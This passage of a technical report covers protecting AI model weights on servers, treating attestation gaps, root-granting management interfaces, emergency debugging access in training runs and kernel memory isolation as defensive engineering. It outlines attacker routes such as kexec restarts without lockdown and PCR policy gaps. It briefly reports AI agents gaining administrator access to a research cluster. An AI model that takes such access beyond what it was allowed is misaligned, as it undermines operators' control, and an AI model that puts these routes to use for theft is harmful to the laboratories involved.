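On a host that keeps its boot settings in an ordinary file, this can work even under Secure Boot, because the kernel is unchanged and its signature is still valid. It fails on distribution kernels that turn lockdown on whenever they detect Secure Boot. The table shows what happens on a host with the full chain.

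| What the attacker tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Add a setting outside the signed image | The image ignores it, and the host starts with lockdown on |
| Edit the command line inside the image | The signature no longer matches, and the firmware refuses to start it |
| Edit system files on the verified partition | dm-verity finds the mismatch when the kernel reads the block |
| Turn off Secure Boot through the firmware, then start an altered image | The host starts without lockdown, but PCRs 7 and 11 have the wrong values, so neither the TPM nor the key server releases a key |
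| Make the firmware trust the attacker's own signing key | The same, because PCR 7 also records the trusted keys |
| Start an older signed image with a known flaw | The firmware and the TPM may both accept it, but a key server with an up-to-date list refuses |

Where the chain refuses, the attacker can take the host out of service but can't get the weight key.

Older images are a weakness in designs that rely on the TPM alone. A signed policy is convenient because it lets any properly signed image unlock the disk, but that includes outdated images. To prevent this, the operator has to revoke old images in the firmware or have a key server decide whether to release the key.

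Sidero Labs lets operators drop PCR 7 from the key-release policy, because routine updates to the firmware's list of revoked software change the register's value and can lock a host out of its own disk. But with Secure Boot off, a unified kernel image can accept a command line from outside. According to the systemd project, whose boot software Talos uses, kernel configuration goes into PCR 12. A policy that checks only PCR 11 could therefore release the key to a host that an attacker has started without lockdown. An operator who drops PCR 7 should check PCR 12 instead.

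Kexec is another way around the firmware. Lockdown requires the new kernel to have a valid signature, but whoever loads it chooses its command line, so root could start the same signed kernel again without lockdown. The PCRs keep their old values because the machine itself hasn't restarted, so a key server that accepts the values of a fully started host would approve this one too. Setting kexec_load_disabled early in boot prevents this.

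Withholding the decryption key also doesn't protect weights left in memory from before the restart. Memory chips can keep their contents through a quick restart, so an attacker who boots their own system might find parts of the model there. Server firmware often clears memory at startup, but operators should confirm that theirs does.

### What attestation misses

Attestation describes the state of a host at boot. If an attacker takes over the kernel an hour later, the PCRs don't change, and the host already has the key and the weights. Repeating the attestation every few minutes doesn't help, because the TPM signs the same values again.

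An attacker who can't change the system image has to break in again after each restart, so frequent restarts shorten the time available for a slow theft. They do little against a theft that takes only a minute or two.

Attestation can also miss settings that the boot process reads from a writable disk. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the PCC program that sets up each node at boot. The program runs as root and unpacked archives without checking where their contents would end up, so an attacker who could supply a node's configuration could write files as root. According to Apple's description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685*, the attacker needs a privileged position on the network.

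Sentry's researcher used the flaw to plant a logging configuration that made the node send an outside server its telemetry, including token counts, response times and identifiers of the apps making requests. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, attestation appeared to confirm that the node had the approved software but did not measure the writable files, so an altered node could look identical to a clean one. The researcher tested the attack only in Apple's research environment, not on production servers. Apple has fixed the flaw and paid a $150,000 reward.

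The demonstration leaked metadata, not weights, but writable files on an AI host could also determine where crash dumps go, which monitoring programs start and what level Yama is set to. These settings belong in the signed image. If they have to vary between hosts, each host should measure them before it requests the key.

The chain also depends on the people who control its signing keys. The security company Trail of Bits argued in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives Apple's users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. A laboratory that protects its own weights has a similar problem with insiders, because anyone who can sign images or add one to the key server's list can get the weight key sent to a host running software of their choice. Two-person approval is as important for these changes as for direct access to the weights.

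Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a partial solution for the NVIDIA-based version on Google Cloud. Attestation of components that could leak user data if compromised relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so compromising one vendor shouldn't be enough to fake an approved host. Apple also keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. A laboratory could protect the key that decrypts its model weights in the same way, but an attacker inside the serving process would still have access to the decrypted weights.

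### How much the missing shell slows an attacker

An attacker who already runs code in the serving process doesn't need a shell to run programs. Their code can make system calls directly, and they can bring their own tools. The serving container usually includes Python and often a shell, even if the host has neither.

Removing tools from the image does more against people who rely on them. Stolen SSH credentials are useless on a host without SSH, an administrator can't casually copy files from a machine they can't log in to, and automated attacks often assume a shell is present. The host also has fewer programs that might contain flaws. For example, the CVE-2026-46333 exploits used programs such as chage and pkexec, which a minimal image can leave out.

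PCC's rule that only signed code may run is a much stronger barrier, because it also stops attackers from running their own programs. The rule would be hard to apply on most GPU nodes, because common serving software compiles parts of a model when it starts, and Python can run new code without creating a new program file. Apple avoided the problem by writing its own machine-learning software for these servers.

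None of this removes flaws in the kernel. The cloud platform Cozystack, which runs on Talos, confirmed in *CVE-2026-43499 (GhostLock)* (2026) that current Talos releases had a kernel vulnerability. It saw no viable attack by its own customers, because they can't run native code in containers on its management machines. It still recommended updating to Talos 1.13.6, which fixed this vulnerability and two others. A host that runs code written by AI agents doesn't have Cozystack's protection, so it depends on the update.

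### Management interfaces that amount to root

A host without a shell can still allow root access through its management interface. Bottlerocket's image has no shell, but AWS notes that a control container, which is on by default, can run commands and open shell sessions. From there, a user can turn on the admin container and get a root shell on the host, according to Bottlerocket. On a default installation, permission to open a session through AWS can therefore lead to root access. Operators who don't need the control container can disable it.

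In 2026, Talos added a comparable route, a debug command that starts a privileged container from any image the user chooses (Sidero Labs, *From image integrity to zero-trust clusters*, 2026). The container shares the host's view of processes and the network. Talos can verify container image signatures, but it accepts an image without verification if no rule matches, according to Sidero Labs' *what's new in talos*. The operator needs a rule that covers every image to keep unsigned tools out. The machine configuration can also change kernel settings and load modules.

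From version 1.14, Talos can run Kubernetes and its containers in a sandbox, separate from the operating system's processes. New clusters use the sandbox by default, but operators of upgraded clusters have to enable it. The sandbox helps protect the operating system from a compromised container. It probably protects the weights less, because the model server runs in the same sandbox as the other containers.

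On Container-Optimized OS, administrators create accounts and SSH keys through the cloud project's metadata. Anyone who can edit that metadata can give themselves a login and then become root with sudo. On any of the three Linux systems, a user who is allowed to start privileged containers through Kubernetes can also gain root access to the host.

An attacker who gets root through one of these interfaces is still subject to lockdown, Yama and any SELinux policy that applies to the container they are in. Operators should therefore configure those restrictions as if the host had a root login, and protect the management interface's credentials as carefully as a root password.

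## Emergency access and debugging in large training runs

When one GPU fails in a large training run, thousands of others usually have to wait. An engineer who can log in as root and attach a debugger can sometimes find the fault sooner, so laboratories are under pressure to keep that access open at all times. Anyone with that access can also copy the weights. However, most failures don't require anyone to log in, and engineers can diagnose many of the rest without the real weights.

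### How often large runs fail

Even very reliable parts fail often when there are enough of them. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of a network link that fails once in five years, or 43,800 hours. In a cluster with 100,000 such links, the expected time to the first failure is about 26 minutes.

According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Meta's 2024 Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and hardware caused 78% of them. Automated recovery kept the run productive more than 90% of the time.

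Three reports from 2026 give newer figures: *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, covers a later Meta run; Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* covers a smaller cluster; and the third is Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*.

| Run | GPUs | Interruptions | Per 1,000 GPUs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 0.47 |
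| Meta, later run | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | About 0.3, assuming eight GPUs per server |
| Lablup | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 0.61 |
| Reflection AI | 6,144 | 103 in 21.9 days | 0.77 |

The definitions of an interruption differ, so the last column allows only a rough comparison.

At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes and up to 10 minutes to recover from each. *Leto* (2026) cites a similar projection, one failure every 14 minutes at 131,072 GPUs. The cost of an idle cluster at Meta's rates is:

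- 100,000 GPUs × 10 minutes ≈ 16,700 GPU-hours per failure
- 80 failures per day × 16,700 ≈ 1.3 million GPU-hours, out of 2.4 million available

At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, each failure costs about $50,000. Having the whole cluster wait 15 minutes for a second person to approve an engineer's login would add $75,000.

Meta restarted only the affected part of the run while the rest continued. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised productive time from 44% to 80%.

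### Which failures need a person

In Reflection AI's reinforcement-learning run on about 10,500 GPUs, automatic recovery resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures. Only two failures required staff to restore service after automatic recovery failed. Meta's automation also handled most hardware failures.

Hangs, silent data corruption and slow nodes are harder, and they create most of the pressure for direct access.

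When a training job hangs, it stops making progress without reporting an error. The logs may show nothing until a timeout of 30 or 60 minutes, according to Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. One hang took their engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand.

Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware computes wrong numbers without reporting an error. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven hosts, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

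One slow node delays all the others, because each training step waits for the slowest node. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4,096-GPU job at Tencent that lost about 23,758 GPU-hours, 7% of its total, to slowdowns.

### What the diagnostic tools expose

| Tool | What it shows | Does it expose weights? | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack sampler, such as py-spy | Which function a process is running | Not in its normal output, but it needs permission to read the process's memory | The process writes out its own call stack |
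| CUDA debugger | The live state of a GPU program | Yes | A dump without memory, or a debugger on a node with dummy weights |
| Full GPU core dump | The state of the GPU at a crash | Yes | A dump without memory, or only the error log |
| Communication-library log | Which GPUs joined each data exchange and how far it got | No | None needed |
| GPU kernel trace | Names and timings of GPU kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU | No, but the collector runs inside the training process | Timings that the training code records itself |

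Py-spy shows what a Python program is doing by reading its memory from a separate process. ByteDance uses it to diagnose hangs, and Tencent runs it continuously on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. Continuous use means that a monitoring program on each node always has permission to read the training process's CPU memory, including any checkpoint copies there. Yama level 3 would block py-spy. Python's built-in faulthandler module doesn't need access to another process, because it prints the call stack from inside the training process.

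GPU core dumps are easier to make safe. A lightweight dump, without memory contents, still identifies the GPU kernel that crashed, the type of error and the instruction involved. In *CUDA Core Dump* (2025), Kaichao You describes using such a dump to trace a misleading error message in the serving program vLLM to the right kernel. NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* also lists a mode that only logs the error. vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* shows how to trigger the same kind of dump by hand when a kernel hangs instead of crashing.

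These dumps can't show which wrong values in memory led to a crash. Some hardware errors, such as a faulty link between GPUs, don't produce a dump. Kaichao You also advises against leaving dumps enabled in production because the feature slows the GPU, so engineers may have no dump of a rare crash.

Crash dumps can still contain traces of the weights even if they omit GPU memory. The crash normally aborts the CPU process too, which can produce an ordinary core dump containing checkpoint copies, so operators have to disable that dump separately. NVIDIA lists no option to omit GPU registers, which may hold small fragments of weights. Operators should set the dump options in environment variables when they launch the job, because these override any changes the program makes later.

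When a training run hangs, communication-library logs are the best substitute for logging in to diagnose it. Meta's tool collects these logs every 5 to 20 seconds and uses them to find the GPU that the others are waiting for. The logs use less than 1 MB per GPU and contain no weights. In tests with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, the tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

GPU kernel traces help find slow nodes. Tencent's monitoring system, which combines them with stack samples and timings of training phases, slows training by less than 2%. The traces are harmless, but the tracing library runs inside the training process and can read whatever that process can, so a laboratory should review the library as carefully as the training code.

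### A break-glass procedure

Break-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, is temporary access for emergencies that nobody holds in normal times. hoop.dev, a company that sells access-control software, recommends that every use have a justification, an approval and a later audit. A fuller procedure for a node that holds weights could work like this:

1. An engineer requests access to one node, stating the fault, the tools they need and how long they expect to take.
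2. A second person approves or refuses the request. They should know enough about the fault to ask why a safer tool won't work.
3. A separate service issues a credential that works only on that node and expires after, for example, 30 minutes.
4. The engineer connects through a gateway that records commands and output, and stores the recording where the engineer can't change it.
5. When the time runs out, the gateway closes the open session as well as refusing new ones.
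6. Someone who took no part in the session compares the recording with the request.
7. The operator wipes the node and restarts it from a signed image before it can fetch the weight key again.

The gateway has to be on another machine, because anyone with root access could switch off a recorder on the node. Even then, the recording may show that an engineer ran a script but not what the script did. It can also capture secrets, such as a key printed on the screen, so the recording needs protection too.

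The main reason to rebuild the node is that a program the engineer started can keep running in the background after the session ends. Rebuilding takes much less GPU time than stopping a run. Reflection AI tests every repaired node for up to two and a half hours before returning it to service, which uses up to 10 GPU-hours on a four-GPU node.

None of these steps physically prevents theft during the session. A 30-minute session is far longer than the 80 seconds a fast network needs to send a 1 TB model, so limits on outgoing traffic still matter. The procedure mainly deters insiders and makes stolen credentials less useful.

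Approval also has to be available at night. Reflection AI keeps two people on call at once, in 24-hour shifts, so a second approver would be available at any hour. But two colleagues under the same pressure to restart a run may get used to approving each other's requests. A security engineer from another team would be more independent, though perhaps slower and less able to assess the fault. hoop.dev would let software approve low-risk requests, but root access to a node with readable weights isn't low-risk.

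### Live nodes, cleared nodes and dummy weights

Entering a live node gives engineers the most information, because the failed process is still there, but it also exposes the weights. At Yama level 3, permitting a debugger requires a reboot, which would destroy the evidence. The operator therefore has to decide before the run whether to allow live debugging, for example by replacing level 3 with an SELinux policy that has a narrow exception.

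In the second design, the operator stops the training process and erases GPU memory, the page cache, checkpoint buffers and keys before giving anyone access to the node. Old weights can remain in free memory, so a thorough wipe may require a restart, which can make a temporary fault disappear. The operator can preserve much of the evidence by collecting call stacks, communication logs and a dump that excludes memory contents before the wipe.

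The third design reproduces the fault with dummy weights. ByteDance does something close to this when a run produces invalid numbers. Each machine loads a reference model with the same structure as the real one but predefined weights, and runs one training step on a fixed input. Healthy machines produce exactly the same output, so any machine with a different result is faulty.

If that test finds nothing and simpler remedies fail, ByteDance splits the machines into groups and reruns a smaller version of the job on each group, then repeats this with a different split. Suppose machine 13 is faulty in a set of 24, numbered from 0. The first round uses six groups of neighboring machines, and the group of 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. The second round groups every sixth machine together, and the group of 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both groups. This method should also work with dummy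 weights, unless the fault appears only with particular values.

| Fault | Live node | Cleared node | Dummy weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken GPU, network card or cable | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the fault persists |
| Hung job | Yes | Only from evidence collected beforehand | Only if the hang happens again |
| Slow node | Yes | Often, with hardware tests | Yes, if the slowdown returns under load |
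| Silent data corruption | Yes, but it can take days | Sometimes | Often, but not if it depends on the real weights or data |
| Crash in a GPU kernel | Yes | Often, from a dump without memory | Yes, if the same inputs trigger it |
| Training instability caused by the model itself | Yes | No | Rarely |

Hardware tests on a cleared node can miss silent corruption. At ByteDance, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool found only 70% of cases.

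It is often best to replace suspect machines first and diagnose them later. ByteDance sometimes replaces a whole group of eight machines with standby machines when only one or two are faulty. When one training run hung, it removed six machines and, after several days of testing, found defective GPU cores in two of them.

This also makes careful approval practical. A 15-minute wait for approval wastes 25,000 GPU-hours if 100,000 GPUs are idle, but only 2 if the run has restarted and a single eight-GPU machine is idle.

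### What laboratories and cloud providers say they do

Alongside its two-person approval for access to weights, Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had tightened its change management, the process for approving changes to systems. These measures were mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers outside governments. At the time, Anthropic's policy did not promise to stop "sophisticated insiders", including people who could request temporary access to systems that process weights, so it would not have covered an engineer with break-glass rights. The policy had reached version 3.3 by May 2026, according to Anthropic's list of revisions.

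Reflection AI builds one software image for each run and also uses it for debugging sessions and restarts. Engineers therefore debug the same software that failed, and nobody has to install tools on a node during an emergency. The company also records every failure and restart in a shared logbook. It released Beam's weights publicly, so it had less reason than most laboratories to guard them.

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google Cloud's Access Approval let a customer approve or refuse access to its data by the provider's support engineers. Microsoft exempts some emergencies, such as major outages, from this requirement, so a laboratory that rents GPUs should ask what happens in those cases. Neither product controls what the laboratory's own engineers do on its nodes.

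### Do restrictions slow research more than they help?

Engineers have good reasons to resist restrictions. Hard faults can take days to find even with full access, and ByteDance notes that diagnostic tools often lag behind new GPU hardware. Security measures can also cause failures. At Reflection AI, credentials that software used to identify itself expired mid-run and crashed the job.

But large runs don't seem to depend on broad access to keep going. Reflection AI raised the productive share of its run from 73.2% to 92.3% with fixes that included better alert thresholds, checkpoint timing and hardware detection. At Lablup, 33.3% of automatic restart series succeeded, compared with 12.5% for manual recovery. That comparison covers only 12 automatic series, and people may have handled the harder cases.

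The evidence that standing access is dangerous is less precise, because laboratories rarely publish details of insider theft or stolen credentials. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. Cerbos' *The kill switch that never got pressed* argues that broad, permanent credentials made the wider incident worse, and that short-lived permission for each action would have limited it. Cerbos sells authorization software, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Still, a stolen 30-minute credential for one node is much less useful to an attacker than a permanent root credential, which works at any time on every node it covers.

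Permanent root access for every training engineer therefore looks hard to justify. The case for restricting it is strongest at laboratories that already have automatic recovery and spare machines. Each delay would do much more harm at a laboratory without them, so it should probably put both in place before it tightens access.

### When emergency access becomes routine

hoop.dev warns that relying too much on emergency access weakens normal security rules. The number of failures makes this likely in large runs. With 80 failures a day, even if only one in ten led to a request, approvers would see eight a day. They might soon stop reading them closely. Engineers might then ask for longer sessions, or leave a debugging container running because they expect to need it again.

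A laboratory can detect this by tracking a few measures:

- Sessions per 100 failures. If the number rises while the hardware stays the same, engineers are using emergency access for ordinary work.
- Approval time and refusals. Approvals within seconds and no refusals suggest that nobody is checking.
- Sessions without a matching failure. An independent logbook with timestamps makes these easy to find.
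- Repeated reasons. If engineers keep logging in to read the same value, the laboratory should add it to its normal monitoring.
- Nodes that return to service without a rebuild. Each one may still be running something from the session.
- Data sent out during sessions. Reading logs and call stacks shouldn't require gigabytes of outgoing traffic.

Repeated requests to access the same node can have an innocent cause, such as unreliable hardware. At Lablup, three of 63 nodes accounted for more than half of the cases in which operators excluded a node from a job. Replacing such nodes would remove a reason to log in.

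## Removing weight pages from the kernel's direct map

A security policy can stop root from asking the kernel for the weights, but the kernel can still read them through the direct map. Linux's memfd_secret system call lets a program take pages out of the direct map, so many kernel bugs and processor flaws can no longer expose them. It suits a decryption key much better than a whole model, mainly because a GPU can't fetch data from the memory it provides. Kernel developers are working on methods with less overhead and broader uses, mostly to protect virtual machines.

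### How the direct map makes bugs worse

The direct map places physical memory at consecutive kernel addresses. If a driver flaw lets an attacker choose the address from which the kernel copies data, the attacker can start at one end of the map and read nearly the whole host. Without a direct map, the attacker would have to find a kernel address that maps to the serving process's pages, and there might not be one. Linux randomizes the map's starting address at boot, but a single leaked kernel pointer can reveal it. Corbet (2026) says in *More efficient removal of pages from the direct map* that a stray pointer can also corrupt data anywhere in the system.

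Speculative-execution attacks can leak kernel memory without a bug in the kernel's logic. A modern CPU guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. If it guesses wrong, it discards the results, but the data it touched leaves traces in its caches, which an attacker can detect by timing memory accesses. In a Spectre-type attack, an unprivileged attacker trains the CPU to guess wrong inside the kernel, so that the kernel briefly reads an address the attacker chose. Permission checks don't help, because the read happens only in instructions whose results the CPU discards.

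In *Direct Map Removal Support for guest_memfd*, a proposed kernel change, Roy explains that if the kernel's page tables have no entry for a page, the hardware blocks a speculative read through the direct map before it leaves a trace.

These leaks are usually slow. At an assumed 10 KB per second, an attacker would need more than three years to copy a 1 TB model, but only a few milliseconds to copy a 32-byte key once they had found it.

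### memfd_secret step by step

Linux has had memfd_secret since version 5.14 and has enabled it by default since version 6.5, according to Linux man-pages' *memfd_secret(2)*. The manual and the kernel source code by Rapoport (2021) describe the following steps:

1. **Creating the file.** The program gets a file descriptor for an empty file that exists only in memory. It sets the file's size once and can't change it later.
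2. **Mapping the file.** The program maps the file into its address space. The kernel counts the mapping against the program's limit on locked memory, which is memory that the kernel may not swap to disk. It also marks the mapping so that core dumps leave it out. At this point it hasn't allocated any pages.
3. **Touching a page.** The first access causes a page fault, in which the CPU hands control to the kernel because an address has no page behind it. The kernel allocates a single page, usually 4 KB, fills it with zeros and removes its entry from the direct map. It then flushes the old entry from the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), where each CPU core caches address translations. Otherwise a core could keep using the old entry.
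4. **Refusing other requests.** Much of the kernel reaches a program's memory through get_user_pages, a function that finds the physical pages behind a program's addresses and holds on to them. This function refuses secret pages.
5. **Freeing the page.** The kernel puts the page back in the direct map and immediately overwrites it with zeros, which it doesn't do for ordinary memory by default.

### Which reads fail

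*secretmem* (Rapoport, 2021) added tests to the kernel that check that process_vm_readv and ptrace can't read secret memory. Reads through /proc/pid/mem also depend on get_user_pages, so they fail too. The kernel refuses these reads even to root, and the refusals don't depend on Yama.

An attacker who can attach a debugger to a process can still make it read its own secret memory. Cook (2021), in *mm*, did this with GDB and printed the value, during a mailing-list discussion before Linux adopted memfd_secret. He concluded that the feature added little against an attacker with that much privilege, and asked whether clearing the dumpable flag would have the same effect. He saw more value in memfd_secret against flaws that let an attacker read or write kernel memory.

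An attacker who passes the attach-type check could also copy the file descriptor with pidfd_getfd and map the secret file directly. The program can prevent this by closing the descriptor after mapping the file, which leaves the mapping in place. Yama level 3 blocks both attaching a debugger and copying the descriptor.

It's less clear whether eBPF can read secret memory. *memfd_secret(): opt-in visibility for security monitoring (eBPF/audit)* (BoxStrikesTeam, 2026) reports that the helper bpf_probe_read_user returns an error on it. But this helper, like the kernel's ordinary functions for copying data to and from a program, uses the page tables of the running process, and the owner's page tables still contain the page. The error may only mean that the page wasn't present yet. Operators should assume that a root attacker who can load tracing programs can read secret memory while its owner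 runs. The newer helper bpf_copy_from_user_task uses get_user_pages, so it should fail.

Secret memory is particularly useful on a host with lockdown in integrity mode, which leaves /proc/kcore readable. Hildenbrand (2021), in *memfd_secret() in 5.14*, lists that file among the easy routes to memory that secret memory blocks. An operator who can't use confidentiality mode can still use secret memory to keep a key out of /proc/kcore. Hildenbrand warns that root may still have other routes to the key, including crash dumps and the kernel debugger.

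| Route | Does it reach secret memory? |
|---|---|
| process_vm_readv, ptrace reads and /proc/pid/mem | No |
| A debugger that makes the owning process read the memory | Yes, unless Yama is at level 3 |
| Core dump of the owning process | No |
| /proc/kcore | No |
| eBPF programs that run while the owning process is running | Probably |
| Crash dump of the whole host | Possibly, depending on what the crash kernel saves |
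| Speculative reads through the direct map | No |
| Code inside the owning process | Yes |
| A kernel-level attacker who creates a new mapping | Yes |

Secret memory makes a kernel-level attacker's job harder but doesn't prevent access, because the physical page still exists and the owner's page tables contain its location. According to the Linux man-pages, an attacker can walk the page tables and create new entries, or start a privileged program that uses ptrace on the owner. This is easy for someone who can load a kernel module. It's much harder for someone whose exploit can only read from chosen addresses, or only chain together short pieces of existing kernel code, because the kernel has no ready-made function that reads secret pages.

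### Why secret memory doesn't suit weights on a GPU node

A GPU can fetch weights from CPU memory only if that memory is pinned. To pin memory that a program has already allocated, NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver calls pin_user_pages, which, like get_user_pages, refuses secret pages. Registering secret memory with CUDA for direct transfers should therefore fail. Network cards that read a program's memory directly have the same problem.

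A program can still copy weights from secret memory to the GPU through the driver's own pinned buffer, but this is slower. That buffer is ordinary memory in the direct map, so every weight passes through directly mapped memory each time the model loads. Secret memory would then protect only copies that stay in CPU memory after loading, and a careful loader wouldn't leave any there.

Loading weights into secret memory is also awkward. Direct I/O bypasses the page cache, but it can't write to secret memory because it has to pin the program's pages, which the kernel doesn't allow for secret memory. An ordinary read works, but it leaves a plaintext copy in the page cache even if the disk is encrypted.

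A whole model would also run into other limits:

- **Locked memory.** Many systems let an ordinary process lock only 8 MB by default. Administrators of GPU nodes often raise this limit anyway, because fast networking needs a lot of pinned memory.
- **Small pages.** A 1 TB model fills about 244 million pages of 4 KB, and each one needs its own page fault and TLB flush. At an assumed 5 microseconds per page, that adds 20 minutes to a load on one thread. More threads would help less than usual, because on most x86 servers each flush interrupts the other cores.
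- **Fragmentation.** Linux builds the direct map from pages of 2 MB or 1 GB where it can, so that one TLB entry covers more memory. To remove a 4 KB page, it has to split the larger page around it, which can slow down unrelated kernel work. Corbet reports that earlier measurements by Rapoport showed a smaller slowdown than some developers had feared.
- **Fixed location.** The kernel can't move secret pages, for example to bring them closer to the CPU that uses them. As Hildenbrand explained, moving a page would mean mapping it temporarily, and other CPUs could expose the data during that time.
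- **Hibernation.** The kernel blocks it while any program uses secret memory, which hardly matters on a GPU server.

On some Arm systems, memfd_secret returns an error because Linux can't remove single pages from a direct map built from large ones, according to a patch description in a syzbot log. Operators of nodes with Arm CPUs, such as NVIDIA's Grace, should check whether memfd_secret works before they rely on it.

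None of these limits matters for a key, which fits in one page. memfd_secret works best when the serving program decrypts its own weights, because the program then holds the key. The program has to protect every copy of the key, including those in the network buffer where it arrived and in the encryption library's working data. AES-256, a common cipher, expands the 32-byte key into 240 bytes of round keys, and anyone who reads those can recover the original. memfd_secret doesn't help with disk encryption, because the kernel needs that key.

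### Address-space isolation

A program has to ask for secret memory, but address-space isolation (ASI), which Google engineers have developed for several years, would protect all programs automatically. Linux Plumbers Conference's *Address Space Isolation* (2024) describes how ASI divides memory into sensitive pages, which may contain secrets, and nonsensitive ones. The kernel gets a second, restricted address space that leaves out the sensitive pages.

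In the slide deck *Let's merge ASI*, Jackman (2025), the engineer who leads this work, explains how the kernel would switch between the restricted and full address spaces. It runs in the restricted space by default. When it touches user data, a page fault occurs, and the kernel switches to the full space and carries on. Before switching, it clears the CPU's branch predictor, which the user's program may have trained to mislead the kernel. On the way back, it clears the caches and buffers in which secrets may have left traces. Clearing them is slow, but Jackman expects switches to be rare because much of the kernel's work doesn't touch user data.

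The same rules can protect against attacks that nobody has published yet. Under ASI, the kernel clears the branch predictor whenever control passes from a virtual machine to the host program that runs it. In VMSCAPE, a 2025 attack, a virtual machine manipulates that program's speculative execution. According to Jackman, clearing the predictor this way would have stopped the attack without a separate fix.

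ASI would fit a GPU node better than memfd_secret in one respect. The kernel could still reach user pages when it needed to, so pinning and DMA should work as before. For the same reason, ASI would do little against ordinary kernel bugs. If an exploit makes the kernel read the weights, the read causes a page fault, and the kernel maps the data and continues. ASI is therefore mainly a defense against unprivileged attackers who use speculative execution.

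Speed has been the main problem. Kernel developers told Jackman in 2024 that they weren't interested in a version that protected only against virtual machines, but the first version that also covered ordinary programs "performed very badly", according to his talk abstract *Address Space Isolation is ready* (2025). *Linux Address Space Isolation (ASI) Revived with Reduced Performance Impact*, a news summary by teleforce, reports that Google has since cut the I/O slowdown from 70% to 13%. On a GPU node, the remaining slowdown would mostly affect loading weights and writing checkpoints, since the GPUs do their arithmetic without the kernel.

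### Unmapped memory for virtual machines

Cloud providers want to protect customers' virtual machines from one another. KVM, the virtualization system built into Linux, can store a virtual machine's memory in a guest_memfd, an in-memory file that programs on the host normally can't map. *Direct Map Removal Support for guest_memfd* (Kalyazin, 2026) is a patch series that would also remove this memory from the host kernel's direct map. Roy began the series in 2024, and Kalyazin took it over.

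Kalyazin estimates that this blocks roughly 60% of speculative-execution issues, citing a 2023 paper from the research group VUSec. The estimate counts types of flaw, so it doesn't mean that 60% of attacks would fail. It also covers only reads through the host's direct map. The virtual machine's kernel has its own direct map, so an attacker inside the machine could still use a flaw in that kernel to read weights there.

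The host sometimes needs to read the virtual machine's memory, for example to emulate a disk or network card. Corbet explains that the patches map the memory into the host program that runs the virtual machine, so KVM can reach it through that program's page tables. This protects the memory from another virtual machine's speculative attacks on the host kernel, but a root attacker who takes control of the host program can still read all of this memory.

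Linux normally gives a virtual machine direct control of a device, such as a GPU, by pinning the machine's memory with pin_user_pages. Roy (2026), in *mm*, proposes that the kernel reject memory removed from the direct map everywhere it now rejects secret memory. Pinning would therefore probably fail for a virtual machine with a GPU, as it does for a program with secret memory. Unless developers add another way for devices to reach these pages, the feature will mainly help machines that don't need a GPU.

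The patches don't support direct-map removal for confidential virtual machines that use Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, because the hardware already protects their memory from the host. Jackman (2026), in *KVM*, questioned whether adding support is worthwhile, since the main benefit might be a less severe error when the host kernel accesses that memory by mistake.

### Making removal cheaper

TLB flushes take up most of the time needed to remove pages from the direct map. To reduce this overhead, Jackman proposed __GFP_UNMAPPED, a flag that would let kernel code request pages already outside the direct map. He renamed it ALLOC_UNMAPPED in July 2026. *mm/page_alloc* (Jackman, 2026) describes how the kernel would unmap a whole block at once and then allocate pages from it. With 2 MB blocks, which are common on x86 servers, one flush can cover 512 pages. Removing whole blocks also causes less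 fragmentation than removing scattered pages.

The kernel still occasionally has to reach unmapped pages, for example to fill them with zeros or copy a file into them. Jackman proposes the "mermap", short for ephemeral mapping, which maps pages briefly for one CPU. On x86, the kernel can remove such a mapping without immediately interrupting the other CPUs.

That saving leaves a small gap. In a comment under Corbet's article, Jackman noted that the mapping is private to one CPU only by convention, and that the hardware shares it across the whole process. An old translation can also stay in the TLB after the kernel removes the mapping. LWN's *Leading items* (2026) reports that at a kernel developers' summit in May 2026, Jackman was considering requiring kernel code to flush the TLB before freeing such pages. Without that flush, a page could go to a new owner while the old translation still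 worked.

Jackman (2026), in *mm*, measured how long Firecracker, a program that runs lightweight virtual machines, takes to fill a machine's memory:

| Method | Average time over 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Unmapping without the new allocator | 1.04 s |
| Unmapping with the new allocator and mermap | 313 ms |
| Unmapping with no TLB flush, as a best case for speed | 326 ms |

The 13 ms difference between the last two is noise, so the new method removes nearly all the overhead from flushing. The test doesn't include memory that stays in the direct map, so it doesn't show how much slower unmapped memory is than ordinary memory.

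Mistakes in this code can also crash the host. Jackman tried an earlier version of the guest_memfd patches in November 2025, and the host sometimes crashed when he stopped Firecracker. He suspected that the kernel had failed to put freed pages back in the direct map, so the next kernel code to use one of them hit an unmapped address. On a training node, such a crash could interrupt the whole run.

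### What developers had merged by July 2026

In 2025, developers merged support for mapping guest_memfd memory on the host, which Bonzini described in *Merge branch 'guest-memfd-mmap' into HEAD* as preparation for direct-map removal, among other uses. The removal itself has taken longer. In April 2026, the KVM maintainer Sean Christopherson objected to making guest_memfd itself remove each page from the direct map and restore it (quoted in Itazuri, 2026, *KVM*). Itazuri then agreed to move that work into the kernel's general page-cache code.

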